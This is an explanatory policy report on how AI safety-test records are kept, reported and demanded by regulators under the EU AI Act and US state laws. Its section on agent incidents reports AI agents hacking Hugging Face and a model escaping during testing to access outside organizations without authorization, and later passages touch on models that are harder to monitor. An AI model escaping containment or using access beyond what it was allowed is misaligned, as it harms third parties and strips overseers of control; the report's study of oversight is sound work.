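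The scoring rules determine whether a refusal or a half-right answer counts as a failure. If a person or another AI model grades the answers, the record must also identify the grader and show how reliable the grading is. Tamarack's specialists disagreed with 4 of the 30 grades they checked. At that rate, about 13 of the tested model's 100 answers would have the wrong grade. The specialists' notes would show whether the grader was mostly too harsh or too lenient.

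Readers also need something to compare the score with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological results only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

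The human testers' skill and the hours they worked can change the conclusion in either direction. Tamarack's 12 biologists had no experience with toxins and only five minutes per question. Toxin specialists with an hour per question might have scored 80%, which would make the model look less impressive. Skill and time matter even more in adversarial testing. If testers fail to break a safeguard in 100 hours, that is much better evidence that the safeguard works when they are chemists experienced in attacking AI models than when they are students trying it for the first time.

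### Failed attempts and decisions

A record of elicitation needs to include the methods that didn't work. If an outsider later gets a much higher score by training the model on a few example answers, a complete record would show that Tamarack had never tried this. Without one, outsiders might think that Tamarack had tried it and failed, or that it had succeeded and hadn't reported the result.

Dropped tests matter because a developer can choose which result to publish, and in a safety test it may prefer a low score. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 150 questions correctly, its average score is 50%. But if the developer runs the test five times and publishes only the lowest score, the published score will average about 45%. McCaslin and colleagues describe the opposite practice in tests of general ability, where companies have tried several versions of a model to get a high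 score on a particular benchmark.

Developers can have good reasons to abandon a test, such as a software fault or badly written questions, so the record should include the reason and any partial results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public information rarely lets outsiders determine whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

Finally, the record needs to show who interpreted the results, who approved the release, and what each of them had seen by then. An outsider can't learn this from a record that only uses the phrase "we conclude". Suppose Tamarack's head of safety approved the release. If nobody had told her about the run without refusal training, the company would have a problem with its internal reporting. If she knew about the run and dismissed it, an outsider would need to examine her reasons.

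### What the reporting standards require

STREAM is the most detailed checklist for this kind of test. McCaslin and colleagues published the standard in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, human or other comparisons, and how the results were interpreted. Under STREAM, developers should identify the exact model version and active safeguards, describe their elicitation, report any notable disagreements, and say how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

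The first version of the checklist applies only to question-and-answer benchmarks on chemistry and biology. It measures how well a developer reports a test, so a poor test can get full marks if the developer describes it clearly. It has no item for abandoned tests, although some of Tamarack's most important evidence came from one.

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. At most 23 of the criteria can apply to one test, because some are alternatives. For each test, they counted how many of the applicable criteria the report met at least partially:

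| Model report | Criteria at least partially met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 for a test of laboratory protocols; 8 of 22 for long-form questions on biological risk |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

A developer that copied the best practice from all three reports would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partially and eight of them fully. None of the reports met the other seven, and none included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a clear statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

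These figures probably make the industry's reporting in 2025 look better than it was, because Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. But the companies wrote those reports before STREAM existed and before California's law took effect, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has improved over time. All three researchers helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard, which involves some subjective judgment. To reduce this problem, they had two people assess most tests independently and invited the companies to object.

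Government guidance covers more subjects but is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. NIST wrote that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew attention to the reliability of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps.

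Agents and adversarial testing remain the hardest subjects for these guides. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, left both out of its July guide to best practice. It said that much of its advice also applies to agents, but that they raise further questions about reliability, the software around them and the isolated environments in which testers run them. It referred readers to NIST's draft guide and a protocol from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The most detailed reporting standard available to frontier developers is therefore for question-and-answer tests, but some of the most worrying abilities, such as hacking a network over many hours, require tests of agents.

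### The experienced-auditor rule

Financial auditors in the United States follow a more general rule for how much to record. *AS 1215*, issued by the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of public companies, requires working papers that would let "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions. The papers must also show who did and reviewed each part, and when. The board adapted the idea from a standard for government audits. An amended version of the rule takes effect on 15 December 2026.

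For AI tests, the equivalent reader would be an experienced evaluator who has never worked with the developer. Tamarack's summary would not be enough for this reader, but its full record probably would be. This approach also adapts to new kinds of tests more easily than a fixed checklist does. If a new feature of the surrounding software starts to affect scores, the developer has to describe it because an evaluator couldn't understand the result without that description.

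The rule also requires auditors to keep information that contradicts their final conclusions on significant issues. Team members who disagree with a conclusion should document their disagreement. If the papers don't show that someone did the work, an oral explanation isn't enough to prove it. Auditors must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing their report, and may not delete anything after that. They can add material if they record the date, the author and the reason.

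Understanding a test is easier than repeating it, because an evaluator could follow Tamarack's reasoning years after the company had lost the ability to run the model. But repeating a test can expose faults that no document describes, such as a bug that cut off long answers. The comparison with auditors is also imperfect, because the accounting rule applies to outside firms that check someone else's accounts, while AI developers mostly record tests of their own products and have more reason to leave out bad news.

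### What is hard to preserve

Storage is cheap even for a very large set of tests. If a developer keeps 100,000 test runs of 50,000 tokens each, at about 4 bytes per token, the text takes up 20 gigabytes:

100,000 × 50,000 × 4 bytes = 20 billion bytes

At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, that costs about $5 a year, or about $480 if agents work for days and produce runs 100 times as long.

Keeping an old model runnable is much harder, because chips, software and online services change. The developer can prepare by saving a complete image of the software, copies of the web pages the model used, and the model's answers to a small set of reference questions. If the model gives very different answers on new hardware ten years later, staff will know that the setup has changed. The wording may not be identical, because small differences in how chips carry out calculations can change a model's output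 even at the same settings.

An outside laboratory that tests a model through the developer's interface may depend on the developer for part of its evidence. ARC Prize notes that the adapted harness preserves reasoning from Astra that ARC Prize cannot see. Only OpenAI could add that reasoning to the test record.

Outsiders need a test's content to repeat it, but publishing dangerous content can be unsafe. Under STREAM, a developer can leave sensitive details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that party. Tamarack could publish one redacted question, give the institute the other 149, and let the institute's staff rerun the test on a secure computer. NIST also uses secret questions in an evaluation program it launched in July 2026, to keep models from learning the answers in advance, according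 to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed public report may not let outsiders replicate every result, because the model, the surrounding software or the questions may be private. Outsiders can still write new questions of the same kind and test the released model. If they get a very different score, they have reason to investigate, though they won't know whether the questions or the model caused the difference.

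Human judgment is the hardest part to record. A specialist may feel that an answer would help a novice without being able to say exactly why. Developers can ask two specialists to grade the same answers separately and record how often they agree. Before the test, developers can also write down which results would change their minds. Reed and colleagues found that Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but that readers would have learned more if it had explained how the results combined to indicate higher or lower risk. They accept that a developer may have good reasons for weighing the evidence as a whole, and recommend that it publish an indicative set of warning results that it can revise.

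## What can a regulator demand, and what happened when the EU first asked?

The European Commission can demand documents and answers from the developer of a frontier model, test the model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. By early December 2026, it had asked questions but had not announced any use of the stronger powers. US state laws on frontier AI give officials much less power. In California, New York and Illinois, an attorney general who wants to see a company's test records must rely mainly on older subpoena powers.

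### From a question to a fine

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can request the documentation the Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess whether a developer complies. From Tamarack, it could request the written description of the toxin exam as required documentation and the transcripts as additional information. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a violation, but it must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline, and warn the company about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may answer for the company, which remains responsible for any errors.

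If the answers aren't enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks without first requesting information, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, whose independent experts advise on the Act. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

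*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how much access officials can demand. They may ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. They can ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must remove any technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation. Officials can also have the developer switch off logging, which would stop it from seeing the test questions and training later models to pass them.

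This power could make up for some missing records. If Tamarack had deleted its transcripts, officials could ask the model the same 150 questions with its refusal training removed. They might then find that it outperforms the human experts, which wasn't apparent from Tamarack's published score of 40%. They still couldn't learn what Tamarack's staff knew when the company released the model.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also require new safeguards, but only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Although the article uses the word "requests", a company that refuses one can be fined. If a developer offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make that promise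 binding.

Article 93's clause on complying with existing duties lists Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55, which contains the duty to test. If Tamarack skipped its adversarial testing, the article, read literally, wouldn't let the Commission order it to run the tests. The Commission could instead fine Tamarack for skipping them, restrict the model, or evaluate the model itself and require safeguards if the results were alarming.

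Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds on which the Act allows a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. They include breaking the Act's rules, ignoring an information request, answering one falsely or incompletely, failing to carry out a required measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. In each case, the company must have acted intentionally or negligently.

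A false answer therefore carries the same maximum fine as skipping the tests. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, caps fines for false answers at 1% of turnover, compared with 6% for breaking its main rules, so a platform might risk less by lying than by admitting a violation. The AI Act removes that difference, though a company may still lie if it thinks it won't be caught.

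#### Timing

The Commission can ask questions and run evaluations before it opens formal proceedings, which can end in a fine. It can also order interim measures at that stage, including keeping a model off the market, if there is prima facie evidence of a violation and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. Such cases can be slow. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and first fined it two years later.

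The Commission has five years from a violation to impose a fine or, if the violation continued, five years from the date it ended. Each information request restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A developer that deletes its transcripts after one year could therefore face questions about them for most of a decade.

### The first requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week, so the date of 29 August given in some accounts can't be right.

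Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the requests went to some developers of the most advanced models. She didn't name those developers, and said the Commission had left out others because it had already been in close contact with them. The Commission asked how the companies protect their models and buildings to prevent a person or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules.

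These questions were mostly about a company's general practices, and the public accounts don't mention a demand for the transcripts of a particular test. This was a reasonable start because officials need to know how a company works before they can ask for the right files. But a company can describe good practices without proving that its staff follow them.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, says the AI Office took a very cooperative approach before August. In his view, the requests show that the office now expects companies to have finished their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. The office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their Article 55 duties.

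#### What "simple" means

The Commission titled each document a "Simple request for information". The AI Act doesn't define that term, but EU competition law and the Digital Services Act distinguish a simple request from a request by formal decision. Under those laws, the Commission can fine a company for answering a simple request falsely. To fine a company for not answering, it must first request the information by formal decision.

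Article 91 makes no such distinction. A developer "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91 or for giving a false answer to one. Euractiv nevertheless describes a two-step process, in which the Commission sends a second request if a company ignores the first, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores both. The AI Office has probably borrowed this practice from the older laws to give companies a second chance. A company that ignored the first request would be relying on the Commission's patience, because the Act would already allow a fine.

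### The agent incidents

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the Commission something more specific to ask about. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the EU, although the AI Act may not have required it to (Hennis 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). Both companies also voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin 2026).

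The timing of those requests is unclear. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates them to October. But when Virkkunen discussed the requests publicly on 14 October, she listed the same three subjects as in August: security, external evaluation and monitoring. The Commission may have sent new requests about the incidents in October, or the August requests may already have covered the incidents.

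In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to a report by the news site Rapporteur, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

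On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December, the Commission had not found that either company broke the Act.

Companies choose what to include when they volunteer information, but they must address the Commission's questions when they answer a formal request, and they can be fined for a misleading omission. Even companies that have already disclosed an incident may not give a complete account in response to the first formal request. In this case, the Commission decided that it needed a second set of answers.

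### Does the Act cover an escape during testing?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can punish either company, because both incidents happened before the models went on the EU market. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Recital 97 in the preamble, quoted in *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), similarly excludes models used before release solely for "research, development and prototyping activities", though developers must comply once they put such a model on the market.

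Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both sides of the argument from Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought its drafters had never imagined agents escaping during tests, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer had put an escaped agent into service.

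An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but it doesn't overcome the wording of the exemption. A leak can do great harm even if the laboratory has put nothing on the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

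Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as its release or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. This reading fits a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Scannell's side could answer that Article 55 requires a developer to consider development risks only for models it eventually sells, so an experimental model that never reaches customers would remain outside the Act.

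The Commission seems to have a stronger legal basis for asking questions than for imposing fines for the escapes. Both companies sell other models in the EU and must assess those models' risks and keep them secure. How a company isolates its experiments is relevant to whether it can protect those released models. A company could refuse to answer questions that concern only an unreleased model, but it would risk a fine if a court later disagreed.

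If the courts adopt the narrow reading, developers will have less reason to be open, because the Act would not require them to report an escape and a voluntary report would give the Commission material for an investigation. The scientific panel already worries that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. But applying the Act to every experiment would put ordinary research under a regulator's supervision, which the exemption was meant to prevent. The official's proposed dividing line, an effect outside the testing environment, would avoid most of that supervision, but legislators would need to write it into the Act to make it secure.

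### What US states can obtain

None of the three state laws lets officials run their own tests on a model. Under these laws, states mainly receive short documents that developers write, and officials must use other laws to demand the records behind those documents.

| Authority | What the developer must send | What officials can demand | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Serious incident reports; model reports from Code signatories | Documents, answers and access to the model | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
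| California | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Documents, testimony and written answers, through the attorney general's general subpoena power | The attorney general asks a court to order compliance |
| New York, from 2027 | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Documents and testimony, through the attorney general's powers over business fraud and illegality | The attorney general asks a court to order compliance |
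| Illinois, from 2027 | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use; a redacted audit report from 2028 | The redacted audit report; other records through the attorney general's consumer fraud powers | The attorney general asks a court to order compliance |

#### Illinois

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must send a redacted copy of its yearly audit report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 30 days of receiving the report. The Illinois General Assembly's act also lets both authorities see the report on request, but only "with redactions". The developer may redact it on the same grounds as its other published documents, including public safety.

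The auditor has a right to see the unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. State officials therefore start with less information than the auditor, a private firm that the developer hires. If Tamarack's auditor described the abandoned run without refusal training and Tamarack redacted that paragraph on public safety grounds, the state would see only blacked-out text and a short explanation.

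Officials may still be able to obtain the rest. The act's public-records provisions exempt unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that "come into the possession of" state officials, so legislators apparently expected officials might obtain them in some other way. The act also preserves rights and remedies under existing law. The state's consumer fraud law lets the attorney general subpoena a company suspected of deceiving the public, for example by publishing false claims about its tests. It's less clear whether this law would cover a company that broke its framework without misleading anyone.

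Illinois would also learn little from incident reports. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer might not have to report an escaped agent that hacked another company if the agent injured nobody, caused less than $1 billion in damage and did not deceive the developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk.

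#### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use of models, but the law doesn't let the office demand the tests behind them. The attorney general has stronger powers under section 11180 of the state's Government Code and the sections after it, which let the heads of state departments investigate matters within their jurisdiction. They can subpoena documents and witnesses and require written answers before anyone files a lawsuit.

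Because the attorney general's office enforces SB 53, it could use this power to check whether a company had followed its framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, it could have subpoenaed the Safety Advisory Group's notes on the model's autonomy. No public document shows that it did. The subpoena that OpenAI received in September concerned the Hugging Face incident.

New York's attorney general will have a similar route once the RAISE Act takes effect. Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law allows subpoenas in investigations of repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business, and another law allows them in investigations of deceptive practices. A single broken promise might not count as repeated or persistent illegality, although New York also considers an illegal act repeated if it affects more than one person.

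The Department of Financial Services could instead use its rulemaking power to require more detailed reports. A rule takes longer than a subpoena and can't easily target one suspicious result, but the state would receive the information before anything went wrong. The department also has subpoena powers under the laws on banking, insurance and financial services. The RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law, so a developer could dispute whether those powers apply to the Act.

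US federal officials can also use general powers to obtain test records without a federal law on frontier AI. According to Bot Mutiny, Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, the day of Virkkunen's speech. Such a demand works much like a subpoena, and the agency can ask a court to enforce it. Companies can challenge it on constitutional grounds or withhold privileged documents. US officials also have to connect their questions to fraud, deception or some other violation within their authority, whereas the European Commission can ask simply to check compliance.

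### Knowing what to ask and reading the answer

A developer can answer a regulator truthfully and still leave out the evidence that matters. Suppose the AI Office asks Tamarack for "the evaluations used in the decision to release the model". Tamarack can send the test with the 40% score and omit the abandoned run, because the people who approved the release never used it. If the office instead asks for every test of the model's knowledge of toxins, on any checkpoint, including unfinished runs, Tamarack must include the abandoned run or risk a fine for an incomplete answer.

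To write the better question, officials have to know that developers test several checkpoints and sometimes abandon runs. They may also need a hint that something is wrong. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* lets companies that build products on a model report suspected violations. An engineer who knew about the abandoned run could tell the office which file to request. Without such a source, officials depend on what companies have already disclosed. In November, four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been.

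A very broad question, by contrast, could produce more material than a regulator has time to read. If Tamarack had 100,000 test runs averaging 50,000 tokens each, the transcripts would contain about 3.75 billion words. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take 250,000 hours. The European Commission's AI Office has 40 people working on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). If all 40 did nothing but read for 1,600 hours a year, they would need almost four years.

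Regulators could read a random sample instead, but they would need about 3,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of something that happens in 1 run out of 1,000. Reading that many would take one person nearly five years. An AI model could search the full set much faster, but regulators would need to check how often it missed things, and they might have to rely on a model made by one of the companies they regulate.

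Some answers also require specialist knowledge to evaluate. When the Commission asks whether new models are harder to monitor, a company might reply that its monitoring system caught 98% of the bad behavior in a test. Officials would have to ask who designed the test, whether the model could detect that it was being monitored, and what the remaining 2% involved. The scientific panel can help with such questions. At a special meeting on 9 October, it discussed how well people can monitor models and incidents in which developers lost control of them, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

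In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, The Future Society and two other nonprofits point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and call for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary.

The Commission may hesitate to send hostile demands to companies whose help it needs, even when it knows exactly what to ask for. In July, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described how the Commission was relying on negotiated access to American models for its cyber defense plans. Since August, it has been able to demand access to a model for an evaluation, but that power doesn't entitle it to use a company's best model to protect European networks.

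## What legal limits apply to demands for testing records?

No rule in the United States or the EU completely prevents regulators from obtaining safety testing records. Several rules affect what officials can see, how they can get it and whom they can show it to, but most restrict publishing records more than reading them. The more serious obstacle may be that developers who expect such demands write less down.

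### Trade secrets and redaction

According to the Institute for Law & AI, a trade secret is information that a company has kept from its competitors and that gives it an advantage because it is secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause of the Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confidential data about its pesticides. The EPA owed Monsanto compensation for using the data to approve a competitor's product if the law had promised secrecy when Monsanto submitted the data.

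Musser (2026) argues in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that AI companies have unusual reasons to rely on this rule. Copyright may not protect a model's weights, because they come from a mathematical process and have no human author. Much of the progress in AI also comes from know-how that is hard to patent. But Musser finds only one case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. The statute was a Massachusetts law on disclosing tobacco ingredients, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about why it was invalid.

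Tamarack's methods for drawing out a model's abilities could qualify as trade secrets because they might help a competitor. The 62.5% score from its abandoned run is a weaker candidate, because a competitor would learn little from it about how to build a better model. Tamarack would have to argue that each item is a trade secret. xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and argued that the summaries would reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. According to PPC Land, he found that xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough. He also criticized the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

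The state laws on frontier models avoid most of these disputes because they require only summaries and let developers redact them. A redaction must be "necessary" for a purpose the law allows, such as protecting trade secrets, but no official has to approve it first. If Tamarack redacted its abandoned run only to avoid embarrassment, New York's attorney general could argue that the company had failed to publish a compliant document, but would first need to find out what it had redacted.

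The redaction clause in the New York State Senate's amended act covers documents that a developer publishes. It gives Tamarack no right to black out files that the attorney general subpoenas. Regulators can also argue that reading a secret doesn't destroy it, so a confidential demand takes much less from the company than publication would. Musser suggests that legislators who may want to publish submitted records later should avoid promising permanent secrecy and should let companies claim compensation through arbitration. The Supreme Court approved such a system in *Monsanto*. With arbitration, Tamarack would dispute how much it is owed for its secrets, and a court would be less likely to strike down the whole law.

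### Leaks and public-records requests

A company may trust a regulator's intentions but doubt its computer security. In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had stolen documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine from its systems, some of which later appeared online. A similar theft of adversarial testing records could give criminals prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

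Citizens and competitors can also request government files under public-records laws, but the state acts exempt the most obvious files to request. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York exempts both incident reports and assessments of the risks from internal use, and the exemption for incident reports still applies when the state's AI office passes a report to another agency. In Illinois, only staff with a specific need may see the reports on internal use.

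The act published by the Illinois General Assembly exempts incident reports, audit papers and a few other kinds of document from public disclosure, but not test transcripts that officials subpoena from the developer. To withhold those transcripts, Illinois would have to rely on its general exemptions for trade secrets and investigations, which are easier to dispute.

An exemption can also last too long. In New York, a business can ask for an indefinite exemption when it submits records. Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Support* (2026) backs a bill that would make companies reapply periodically. That requirement would suit adversarial testing records, because a prompt that breaks Tamarack's safeguards in 2027 may be harmless by 2032 if the company has withdrawn the model, and researchers could then learn from the file.

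In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that is strictly necessary, keep it secure, and delete it once they no longer need it. The EU's general law on access to documents lets the Commission refuse to release files if doing so would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. A developer therefore can't refuse an information request merely because the answer is confidential. It can ask officials to read the most dangerous material on a secure computer at its own offices, but the officials would then depend on the company to preserve the evidence.

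### Searches and subpoenas

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, including searches of business records. The leading case on routine inspections is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to keep guest registries and show them to the police on demand, and owners who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because owners had no chance to object first. The Court held that they were entitled to "precompliance review before a neutral decisionmaker" (quoted in Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS*, 2015).

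A state law that let inspectors walk into Tamarack's offices and copy its test files on the spot, with a fine for refusing, would probably fail for the same reason. The state could argue that frontier AI is a "closely regulated" industry, for which the Constitution permits surprise inspections. But as the Washington Legal Foundation (2015), a pro-business legal group, points out, the Court had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. According to Little's *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, the decision appeared to narrow the exception.

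The state's best argument would be that the Court refused to treat hotels as a closely regulated industry partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public. Lawmakers have regulated frontier models because the models may pose such a risk. But the state laws are new, mainly require paperwork, and are much less detailed than the rules for a mine or a gun shop.

A company that receives a subpoena can ask a court to review it before facing a penalty for refusing. Officials don't need the evidence of wrongdoing that a search warrant requires. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed agencies to demand records if the inquiry is within their authority, the request is reasonably specific and the material is relevant. An agency may investigate "even just because it wants assurance" that a company is obeying the law, although the statute granting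 the subpoena power may require more.

California's attorney general could therefore demand the records of every toxin test that Tamarack ran on one model between two dates. Tamarack could more easily challenge a demand for everything it had ever written about safety. *Patel* also does not affect record-keeping duties, since the hotel owners did not contest the rule that they keep a registry. The main drawback of a subpoena is delay, during which someone could delete files. In *Patel*, the Court said that police who reasonably suspected tampering could guard a hotel's registry until a judge held a hearing. An order requiring Tamarack to preserve its files would serve the same purpose.

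Unlike EU cartel law, the AI Act doesn't let the European Commission search a developer's offices. The Commission has to rely on information requests and its own tests of the model.

### Compelled speech

A company can argue that a US law requiring it to publish something violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the outcome often depends on which of three tests the court applies. The two tests that are easier for a law to pass apply to commercial speech, which includes advertising and, in some courts, other information tied to a sale.

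| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The required speech isn't commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws survive |
| *Central Hudson* | The speech is commercial | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | The speech is commercial, purely factual and uncontroversial | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws survive |

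Since 2018, courts have narrowed the legal test that disclosure requirements can most easily pass. They have struck down required warnings about cancer risks from acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Scientists also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, so a developer could argue that a required disclosure about it is controversial.

The most relevant recent ruling concerns climate reporting. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on two California laws that the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had challenged (Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). The court let the state require large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own emissions and from the energy they buy, but blocked a requirement to assess climate-related financial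 risks. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court distinguished facts about past emissions from predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject. The ruling is preliminary, and the state can still try to prove its case at trial.

By that reasoning, a score of 40% on Tamarack's toxin exam resembles an emissions figure, because Tamarack measured it, while the statement that releasing the model creates no material catastrophic risk is closer to a climate-risk assessment. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, so a court could uphold part of the requirement and block the rest. The state could reply that SB 53 only requires developers to summarize assessments they made under their own frameworks. But the law also prescribes what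 those frameworks must address, and the court in the climate case objected to a state-prescribed framework.

The court suggested that California could reduce emissions by regulating them directly, which would restrict speech less. By the same reasoning, a law requiring Tamarack to run a test might be easier to defend than one requiring it to publish an opinion about risk, because the testing law mainly regulates what the company does.

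#### The xAI appeal

The judge in xAI's case applied the *Central Hudson* test to California's training-data law. He refused to suspend the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free-speech claim. On appeal, California called the required information "classic commercial speech" that helps consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates for free speech, argued for greater transparency in a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

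Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation thought such a ruling unlikely, but the group had signed a brief against xAI. The decision would bind courts only in the western states, although judges in New York and Illinois could follow it.

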